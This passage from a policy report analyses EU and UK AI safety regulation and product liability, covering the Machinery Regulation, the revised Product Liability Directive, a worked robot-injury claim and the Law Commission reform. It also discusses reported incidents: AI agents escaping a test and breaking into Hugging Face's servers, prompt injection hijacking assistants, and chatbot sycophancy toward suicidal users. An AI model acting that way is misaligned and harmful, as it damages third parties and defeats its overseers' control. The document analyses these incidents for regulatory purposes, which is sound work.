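Machinery makers, including the German industry association VDMA, had complained that they would face two sets of rules for one machine. Legislators accepted much of this argument. The Omnibus cites possible overlaps and the specific nature of the machinery sector, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move frees machinery from the technical obligations in the AI Act itself. There is also a good safety argument for the move, since an engineer who knows how a robot arm can injure a hand is better placed to set an acceptable miss rate than someone writing rules for every use of AI. The Machinery Regulation's limits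 on movement show how specific a sector's law can be.

The case for a single law is that learned systems fail in similar ways wherever people use them. The Omnibus lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to existing product law. A company that sells the same vision model to makers of robots, lifts and toys would also prefer one set of requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, question whether checks designed for other products suit AI. They are criticising the Act's use of sector procedures, but the criticism seems to apply at least as strongly when a sector's law must also supply the requirements.

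Moving a duty from one law to another can also lose part of it. The AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's developer on what information and technical access it will provide. This requirement is not on the list of provisions to be copied either. A robot maker that buys its vision model from a supplier may therefore have to negotiate for facts it needs, such as the lighting in which the model fails. Developers of general-purpose models, however, have a separate duty to inform their customers.

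The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Common rules could cover record-keeping, planned changes and information from suppliers, which hardly differ between a robot and a lift, while sector rules set error rates and physical limits. Small sectors would also not need to find their own AI experts.

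The Commission will face the same choice for other products when it decides which duties to limit by August 2027. It should ask whether the sector's law would let an inspector reject a product for the same failure. The answer may well be yes for some medical devices, whose makers already have to supply clinical evidence for a stated use. It is probably no for talking toys, because no harmonised toy standard yet covers what a toy says.

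## Liability without fault for software in Europe and Britain

The AI Act can keep a dangerous system off the market, but it does not compensate people whom a system injures. In the EU, they rely partly on strict liability for defective products. A 1985 directive introduced this liability with physical goods in mind and left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly covers software. England and Wales may adopt a similar reform.

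### Turning the directive into national law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. The new rules cover products placed on the market from that day. The original text said "after 9 December", but the law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction made the start a day earlier. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

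In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia closest to adoption. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of the drafts have probably become law since, but it is unlikely that all 27 countries will meet the deadline.

Late transposition matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. If a robot sold in Spain in January 2027 hurts someone and Spain has not transposed the directive by then, the victim will have to rely on the old Spanish rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

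### Software and the companies behind it

The directive treats software as a product whether it comes inside a device, as a download or as an online service. It therefore covers an AI assistant that exists only as a website, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover one.

Information, however, is not a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could cite that case, and the user could reply that the chatbot is software and produced the advice by running. The directive does not settle this question, which is close to the one that divided the parties in *Garcia*.

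The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is liable too. If a language model makes a talking toy unsafe, an injured child's family could claim full compensation from either the toy company or the model's supplier. The supplier would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the toy's design or the toy company's instructions.

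If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that warehouses and ships the product may be liable.

Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects. The exemption clearly protects a volunteer, but it less clearly covers a large company that gives away a model's weights. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, and the company may use the free model to attract customers to its paid services.

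### When behaviour is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, its cybersecurity, any recall, and its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, even if the product learned it on its own.

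Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes use by people whose concentration lapses. A European court would probably have given little weight to the argument that Tesla told drivers in its manual to pay attention.

Even so, the concept of a defect fits AI awkwardly. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents an article by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, who argues that courts are used to judging a product's static condition, whereas AI products behave. The law has standards for how people behave but not for how products do. Suppose a robot fails to notice a person once in 100,000 encounters. Since all such robots run the same model, it would be odd to call only the one that hit somebody defective. A court could instead treat the failure rate as a feature of the design and decide whether the public is entitled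 to expect a lower one. It would then need test data, most of which the manufacturer holds.

### Which losses count

The directive covers four kinds of damage to individuals:

- death and physical injury;
- medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

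The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses.

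The directive leaves out much of the harm that a hijacked assistant can do. If an attacker uses a malicious email to make the assistant delete a user's family photographs, the user can claim the cost of restoring them. If the assistant sends the photographs to a stranger or empties the user's bank account, the user has to claim under another law. Where the directive applies, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the maker owes.

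### An injury from a robot, step by step

Suppose a company sells a home robot, and in April 2028 it sends out an update that makes the robot move faster. A week later the robot bumps into a visitor, Anna, at the top of the stairs, and she falls and breaks her wrist. Her treatment costs €2,000, she loses €6,000 in earnings, and the fall destroys her €900 laptop, which she uses both for work and at home. Although she didn't buy the robot, she can claim €8,900, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it.

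Under the ordinary rule, Anna has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. She can easily prove the damage with medical records and receipts. To prove the defect, she needs an expert to show that the updated robot notices people less reliably than the public is entitled to expect.

The causal link is harder, because the robot sometimes failed to notice people before the update too. Suppose it missed 10 people in every million encounters with the old software and 50 with the new. If the old rate was acceptable, the share of failures that the update caused is

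(50 − 10) / 50 = 80%

This would satisfy an English court, which requires only that something be more likely than not, but perhaps not a court in a country that requires near certainty. If the old software had missed 30 people in a million, the share would be 40%, and Anna would probably lose in either court.

Anna does not have these figures, but the company may. Once she has made her claim plausible, for example with the date of the update and a witness's account, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the robot's logs and test results for both versions. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand.

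Anna can also use the directive's presumptions, which let a court infer one fact from another:

| What Anna shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury | Defect |
| The robot is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | Causal link |
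| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Suppose the company hands over thousands of pages of logs that show no obvious malfunction, and its tests never measured how well the robot notices people at the top of stairs. Anna can argue that proof is excessively difficult because she would have to explain the inner workings of a learned model. She does not have to explain what makes this model hard to understand, but she does have to show that a defect is likely. She might do so with a dozen reports of similar collisions since the update and none from the year before. The court would then presume that the robot was defective. It would also presume the causal link, because collisions are a typical result of failing to notice people.

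The company can rebut any presumption. A log showing that the robot stopped a metre away from Anna would probably win it the case. Without such evidence, it needs a defence. It cannot argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from its own updates or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety while it is still able to do so. Anna's compensation could be lower if she was partly to blame for the accident, but not because the robot's owner was partly to blame.

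The manufacturer's remaining option is the state-of-the-art defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the manufacturer can still update the software, the relevant period continues after the sale, so later discoveries count. Finland does not allow the defence.

In 2001 the English High Court held, under the law based on the 1985 directive, that producers cannot escape liability for a known risk by showing that no test could have found the defect in a particular product. The case concerned patients who caught hepatitis C from donated blood. No test could then identify the infected bags, but doctors knew that some bags carried the infection. If other courts take the same view, AI developers will rarely be able to defend themselves by arguing that no test could have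 revealed how a model would behave in a particular situation, because they know that their models sometimes fail in ways they cannot predict.

The company therefore pays. It may then try to recover some of the money from the supplier of its vision model. It can give up that right by contract if the supplier is a small business, but no contract can reduce what it owes Anna.

### Safety rules as evidence of a defect

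A claimant can avoid most of this work by showing that the product breached a safety rule, particularly a specific one. If a law limited home robots to 250 millimetres per second near people, and the log showed this robot moving at 600, the court would presume a defect from that entry alone. The preamble also mentions products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation, so a manufacturer would gain little by keeping no log.

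A general duty helps Anna much less, because showing that the robot broke a rule requiring products to be "safe" would take nearly the same evidence as showing a defect. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy has the same weakness, at least until standards or regulators define the term.

Postponing a rule also postpones the presumption that depends on it. If the AI Act classed the robot's vision model as high-risk, the Act's duties for that model would begin in August 2028, so the robot could not have breached them in April. The presumption may be unavailable for much longer than the delay, because models already on sale when the duties begin are exempt. Someone injured by that robot in 2032 may therefore be no better placed than Anna.

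Anna would still have the other presumptions, and she could argue that the public was entitled to expect an ordinary safeguard even before any law required it. But manufacturers would lose a clear reference point for how safe their robots have to be, and so would victims deciding whether to sue.

### The Law Commission's proposals

In Britain, people still claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published proposals for reform on 8 October 2026 and is taking comments until 14 January 2027. Its project page, *Product liability*, gives late 2027 as the expected date of the final report. Parliament would then have to pass a new law. Northern Ireland is due to put the EU's new directive into law by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so for some years a person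 may be able to claim for defective cloud software there but not in Britain.

The 1987 Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which covers the software inside a washing machine but leaves downloads in doubt. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether to widen the definition, and the Commission now proposes to include software and AI systems however they are supplied. It would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the directive does not mention. A claim about a feed designed to keep teenagers scrolling would therefore be easier to bring under the Commission's proposal. Under the directive, the platform could argue that it provides a service, which is outside the rules unless it forms part of a product.

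European and British law both judge whether a product is defective by the safety that people are entitled to expect. English judges have disagreed about whether it matters that a manufacturer could not have avoided the danger. In a case about infected blood, the court held that this was irrelevant, but in a 2016 case about a metal hip implant, another judge held that it could be relevant. The disagreement matters for AI because developers can truthfully say that nobody knows how to build a model that never makes mistakes. The Law Commission proposes a "clearer and more structured framework" for such decisions. The EU directive lists the circumstances a court should consider but does not say how much weight to give them.

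The English presumption looks narrower than the directive's. The Law Commission proposes a presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism", both for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". The directive requires only "excessive" difficulties, and Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set an even lower threshold, which may conflict with the directive. According to Freshfields, the terms of reference say that AI "is opaque even to experts or AI developers". If so, difficulties of proof will be normal in AI cases, and a court might not consider them exceptional.

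A presumption may also add less in England. The English standard of proof is already "more likely than not", so a claimant who can show that a defect is likely has often proved the case without a presumption. Sharing the risk could matter more. If, for example, a court could award 40% of the loss when there was a 40% chance that the update caused it, Anna would receive something even on the less favourable figures. The Law Commission's list of key proposals does not explain how its mechanism would work.

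Psychiatric harm is the other main difference. The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as a personal injury but lets each country decide whether relatives of the direct victim can claim. The 1987 Act covers impairment of a person's mental condition, but English case law strictly limits claims by people who become ill because of what happened to somebody else, such as a parent whose child has died. The Law Commission proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. In cases like those against OpenAI, the framework's treatment of relatives could decide whether parents can claim for their own illness.

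The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the less powerful companies that deploy their systems. Neither reform would fully solve this problem. Both would let a victim sue the developer directly, but when a deployer has paid the victim, its contract with the developer may still determine who ultimately bears the cost.

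### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to accompany the product directive. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law, including for victims and losses that the product directive excludes, but it would not have imposed liability without fault.

A woman who suspects that an automated hiring system rejected her because of her age, for example, cannot claim under the product directive, because she has suffered no injury and lost no property. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the developer or the employer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before she sued. If she then showed that one of them had broken a duty meant to prevent such harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output. The company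 could have rebutted the presumption. She would still have had to prove that the output harmed her, and national law would have determined which losses she could recover.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in its effort to simplify EU law. The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

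Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also repeatedly said the Act is sufficient. The split only roughly follows party lines. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

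The product directive already makes AI companies liable for defective products that injure people, so the phone charger example is a poor argument for reviving the 2022 proposal. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument, because the directive does not compensate companies and gives a developer a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. But the 2022 proposal would not have made OpenAI pay without proof of fault, so van Sparrentak's demand goes well beyond reviving it.

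Kokalari has a fair point that legislators should see how new rules work before adding more, and no court has yet decided a case under the product directive. But the AI Act is not a substitute for liability, because the fines it lets authorities impose on developers do not go to victims.

### Whether liability makes companies careful

In theory, strict liability leads a company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent (the Hand formula), including ones a court would never notice, such as another month of testing. The EU Product Liability Directive creates a weaker incentive, because a developer pays only if its product was defective, and deciding that can involve many of the same questions as deciding whether the developer was careless.

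The evidence on whether product liability makes products safer is mixed. In a 1983 study for the RAND Corporation, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed manufacturers and found that liability influenced their designs more than regulation did, though it gave them a reason to be careful without any guidance on how. In 2010 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, the sceptics about product liability whom Hylton cites, reviewed statistical studies of small aircraft, cars and a whooping cough vaccine and found no evidence that liability had made any of these products safer.

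Those products already faced close regulation or public scrutiny, which may have left little for liability to add. Most consumer AI faces much less regulation, so liability could matter more there.

The evidence from compensation for injuries at work is more encouraging. American employers pay it whether or not they were at fault, and large employers with worse records generally pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that without this system, deaths at work would be more than 20% higher. But employers know their own accident records well, while most AI developers have no comparable record of the injuries their systems cause.

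Manufacturers' liability can also make users less careful. American manufacturers of small aircraft stop being liable for most accidents once an aircraft is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The study cannot show how liability affects design, since the aircraft were already built. A pilot can also do far more to prevent a crash than Anna could to prevent a robot from bumping into her.

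A different risk is that suppliers will withdraw. Around 1990, American patients sued the suppliers of materials for faulty jaw and breast implants, and some suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2022 that patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. A model supplier that earns €50,000 a year from a robot company but could face a €10 million claim might make the same choice. Withdrawal would be a loss if the robots were useful, but it would also stop suppliers from selling models for uses they have not tested.

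No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist yet. The directive may eventually make one possible, because member states must publish final appeal judgments and the Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030.

### Harm that companies do not pay for

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Let *s* be the share of the loss that the company expects to pay. It will then take a precaution on financial grounds only if

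B < (P₀ − P₁) × L × s

This is the Hand formula with one extra term. If *s* is close to zero, even a cheap precaution can look like a waste of money.

Liability can fail to deter diffuse harm, meaning small losses spread over many people. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of corrupting the photographs of two million people, who would lose €20 each. The expected loss is €4 million, so a €1 million test that prevented it would be worthwhile. But hardly anyone sues over €20. If victims recover 1% of their losses, the company expects to pay €40,000 and has no financial reason to run the test.

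Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) says the small value of each claim is a central difficulty in cases over defective products. Consumer groups in the EU can already sue on behalf of many people. In April 2026 the Law Commission began a separate project on whether to allow consumer class actions. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the British think tank IPPR, argues that UK court procedures currently obstruct people who want to sue technology companies.

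Insolvency also weakens the incentive to make products safe. A start-up with €2 million in assets that causes €50 million of harm can pay only 4% of it, and would pay no more if the harm were greater. Many countries deal with this problem on the roads by requiring drivers to carry insurance, and insurers have reason to charge careless customers more. The directive does not require insurance. It lets member states set up funds for victims who cannot recover anything from an insolvent company, but a fund does not encourage safety unless riskier companies pay more into it.

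The directive does not cover harm to businesses. A factory worker injured by a robot can claim, because the directive protects any individual, but the factory cannot claim for its damaged machines. A self-employed translator cannot claim for lost work files. In England, a person who loses money because of bad advice from an AI system usually has to show negligence or rely on a contract. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement on how English law applies in such cases.

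Excluding businesses as claimants makes some sense when they bought the system, since they can negotiate over who bears the loss. It makes less sense for a bystander such as Hugging Face, which could not have negotiated terms with OpenAI for a test it did not know was happening.

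## What the cases share, and which failures justify a duty on developers

The seven failures range from a robotaxi that drives past a school bus to AI agents that break into another company's servers. The table compares them against the four conditions for placing a duty on the developer:

| Failure | Serious, and hard for victims to judge | Foreseeable | Cheapest for the developer to prevent | Checkable |
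|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with inattentive drivers | Passes: a bystander died | Passes | Passes for the design, though the driver was better placed in the last seconds | Passes for lockouts; uncertain for drivers' attention |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Passes, though the recall listed no collisions | Passes | Passes | Passes for limits on where cars drive; uncertain for software repairs |
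| Medical AI that does worse in hospitals than in tests | Passes | Passes | Uncertain: hospitals control the scanners | Passes for a stated use |
| Toys that discuss sex or knives | Uncertain: much of the likely harm is psychological | Passes | Passes for the toy company, with the model supplier's help | Passes once a regulator sets test conversations |
| Chatbots and suicidal users | Passes if chatbots contribute to deaths, which OpenAI disputes | Passes | Passes for crisis safeguards | Passes for crisis safeguards; uncertain for sycophancy |
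| Prompt injection | Passes where the assistant can spend money or send files | Passes | Passes | Passes for confirmation screens; fails for resistance to every attack |
| Agents that escape a test | Uncertain: the known losses were modest | Passes | Passes | Passes for stopping drills; uncertain for containment |

All seven cases meet the foreseeability test, but this does not mean that AI failures are usually foreseeable. Investigators and lawyers look for cases with earlier warnings, so those cases are the best documented.

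Whether anyone can check compliance depends more on how a regulator words the duty than on the type of failure. Rules that require a particular safeguard are the easiest to check. But a developer can add the safeguard and still leave the danger in place, so a regulator also needs some evidence of results.

Three of the uncertain judgements are especially difficult. One is how serious the harm from escaped agents is, because that depends on disasters that have not happened. Suppose a typical escape costs outsiders $5 million, but one in 1,000 disables a hospital network or a power grid and costs $10 billion. The rare disaster adds $10 million to the average loss, which triples it. If only one escape in a million is that bad, it adds $10,000 and hardly matters. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. But pausing a test after agents reach the internet without permission is probably cheap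 enough to be worthwhile even at $5 million, so the decision to pause doesn't depend on the answer.

For medical AI, the developer and the hospital should each have a duty to prevent failures, because each can do part of the work more cheaply than the other. The developer can test its software on the common scanners once, for all its customers. Only the hospital knows when it has changed a scanner's settings or begun to see healthier patients, and it has the later diagnoses that show whether the software was right.

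The evidence on toys covers what they say, and much less is known about how it affects the children who hear it. A regulator can still require a safeguard if it is cheap and nearly all parents would object to what the toy says, since even a small harm would then justify it, but an expensive safeguard would need better evidence.

### Matching the tool to the failure

Product law's existing tools suit physical injuries. Doctors can date and describe a broken wrist, and recall agencies and courts know how to deal with one. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot or a toy caused one person's psychological harm, so the threat of liability gives companies a weaker reason to prevent it. Requirements that products must meet before sale, such as age checks and crisis detection, should do more to prevent such harm, with a general duty of safety to cover products that nobody thought to list.

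Testing before sale can catch frequent failures. A developer that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Those trials will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but a product used a million times a day will fail that way about ten times a day. For such rare failures, the law has to rely on monitoring, reports of near misses, and recalls, which the developer must show have worked.

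If an attacker is involved, past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods. In these cases, the law should limit what a hijacked system can do and require fast reports of real attacks.

Failures before sale are the hardest to fit into product law. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals for regulating advanced AI overlook how hard it is to create powerful systems safely. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, since the main model involved was not a product. Requiring developers to have test environments approved and to report escapes would suit this danger better than a conformity assessment.

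A product that changes after sale needs a change control plan like those the FDA authorises, and a record of which version was running when.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers' pre-release tests for dangerous behaviour can achieve only a limited amount, because harm usually depends on how and where people use a model. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a malicious web page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model that writes it is not shown the linked page. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, developers would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

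This argument favours duties on deployers, who know more about the setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much the setting can matter. Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

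But Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which together account for most of the seven failures. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the way people use it. Sycophancy, for example, is a fault in the model. It comes from training, and a company that rents the model usually cannot retrain it.

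In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) similarly distinguish a model's general tendencies, such as a willingness to explain how to make bombs, from the safety of a system in a particular context, such as a certain road layout. The law can hold the model's developer responsible for those tendencies and the company that sells the finished product responsible for how it works in context. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give developers some duties, since they want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

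### Resilience and expertise

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that making models behave well is only one defence among many. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence and must become central. Their case is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them.

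Hugging Face was resilient in this sense, since it noticed the attack before OpenAI did and rebuilt its machines, but it had to do the repairs. Unless the developer pays, a policy of resilience leaves the cost with the victim, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences against misuse impose a great cost on the rest of society. Some victims cannot become resilient, such as a child who steps out from behind a school bus and depends on the car stopping.

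Another objection is that regulators don't understand AI well enough to regulate it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing AI agents requires technical expertise and investment that governments currently struggle to provide. This is a good reason to prefer duties that a non-expert can check, such as a limit on where a car drives. A regulator can then save its few experts for harder work, such as judging whether a test environment will contain a new model. It can also charge developers for that work, as the FDA charges device makers that apply for review.

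### What compliance costs

Some of the best evidence on the burden of approval comes from medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of device that the FDA moved into a less strict class with similar devices that stayed where they were. When types such as soft contact lenses moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and entry by new firms rose by 600%. When types such as ventilator tubing moved from the middle class to the lowest, entry by new firms rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Innovation increased most among small firms with little regulatory experience.

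The largest percentage increases start from small numbers. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, puts the increase after a move out of the strictest class at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. Even so, the results suggest that strict review keeps many firms out.

Rogers also found no significant rise in serious injuries and other adverse events after devices left the strictest class, though Fiedler called the earlier version's results on this point mixed and noisy. Adverse events became less common after devices moved to the lowest class. Rogers attributes this to manufacturers losing a legal defence that came with FDA clearance, which left them more exposed to lawsuits. The decline was concentrated among larger firms, which are less able to escape large claims through bankruptcy.

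These results don't show that AI would be as safe without approval, because Rogers studied established products. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can increase the risk, and AI agents are at that stage. The study therefore gives more support to strict checks that regulators later relax than to no checks.

The cost of the EU AI Act is much less certain, because its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost a developer of a high-risk system at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year, most of it for certification. For a firm with annual revenue of €2 million, the Commission's estimate is less than 1% of one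 year's revenue, while the association's figure is 15% of revenue every year. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, both are below 0.01%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports research on the effects of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another study found that firms stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Small firms bore most of the costs, and large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated. The AI Act may have a similar effect. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) cites interviews with 23 organisations, which identified high costs and uneven participation in the committees that write the standards as obstacles, particularly for start-ups and smaller firms.

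The objection that compliance favours large firms is therefore well supported. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. That makes sense for paperwork but not for safety standards, since a small company's robot can break a wrist as easily as a large company's. Regulators can reduce the burden on small firms by publishing free tests and requiring model suppliers to share their test results.

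### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many AI products do not work, and that this is a reason to regulate them even before anyone considers subtler ethical questions. People who argue about the cost of regulation usually assume that the product is useful. One of the paper's examples is MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy.

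Raji and colleagues examined 283 reported failures and sorted their causes into four groups: tasks that no AI could perform, engineering mistakes, problems that appeared after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced most of this list. The case for removing a product that does not work is much simpler than for one that does, because it has no benefits to weigh against its dangers.

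American law already covers much of this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Goods normally come with an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, so a seller cannot avoid all responsibility just by promising very little. But a buyer who relies on a warranty recovers roughly the price of the product, and an injured person needs product liability law to recover losses beyond that.

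The objection about cost has little force against a duty to produce evidence that a product works, because a seller already needs that evidence to claim honestly that it does. The duty would cover a hospital model that misses most cases of sepsis, but not harm from systems that work well. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an AI agent "extremely premature". Four years later, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems because they were good at finding security flaws. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking for hours may also be doing what its designers intended. These cases need duties about control and foreseeable harm that apply however well the product works.

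### A scheduling agent in a hospital

Suppose an Irish hospital buys an AI agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. A firm with 12 employees built it on a large developer's model and sells it to 30 hospitals. Some doctors write "2/52" to mean "within two weeks", and the agent reads this correctly until the large developer replaces the model. The new version sometimes misses the abbreviation and puts the patient in the routine queue. Over two months the agent misplaces 40 of 8,000 referrals, and one patient's cancer spreads before anybody notices.

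The large developer could not reasonably have tested every medical abbreviation, and may not have known that its model was reading referrals. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm than the developer of a system built for one task. But the large developer did know it was changing the model. It should have had to warn its customers, keep the old version available long enough for them to test the new one, and disclose the weaknesses it had found. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, users know best how they will use a system but may not know about failures that others found earlier in the supply chain.

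The small firm chose the model and knew what referral letters contain, so it should answer for the finished product. Its main duty would be to test the agent on real letters after every change of model. At an error rate of 40 in 8,000, a test of 600 letters would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake, compared with 22% for a single hospital that checked 50 letters. The firm can also spread the cost of testing across 30 customers. It could have added a few lines of ordinary code to search for abbreviations like "2/52" and warn staff if an appointment was too late.

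The hospital would have to assign someone to act on those warnings, report mistakes to the firm, and keep a way of booking appointments by hand. It should not have to understand the model. But if it started using the agent to decide which patients were urgent, it would change the system's purpose, which under the EU AI Act can make a deployer the legal provider.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports a similar division, in which whoever controls a part of an AI system is liable for that part. A contract naming the hospital as the system's owner would not by itself make the hospital responsible for a model it could not control.

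An inspector could check all three duties from dated notices, test results and the log of warnings. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough when so many companies share responsibility. The patient should not have to work out which company failed to inform another. Under the EU's new liability rules, the patient could claim from the small firm for a defective product, and also from the large developer if its model was the defective component. The patient could still go uncompensated if only the small firm was liable and it had no money.

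### Licensing and compulsory insurance

A licence permits a company to carry out an activity, so it can cover work done before any sale. A regulator can also restrict or withdraw a licence quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. But like product approval, licensing favours companies that can afford lawyers and long delays. It seems best kept for a few activities that can harm many outsiders, such as running driverless fleets and testing the most capable models.

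Compulsory insurance deals with companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Suppose a firm with €2 million in assets sells a system with a 1% chance each year of causing a €50 million loss. The firm can lose only what it has, so its expected cost is €20,000 a year. A precaution that costs €100,000 and halves the risk would save the firm €10,000 but prevent €250,000 of expected harm. If the firm had to insure the full €50 million, its premium would be at least €500,000. The precaution could then cut the premium by about €250,000, so the firm would have good reason to take it.

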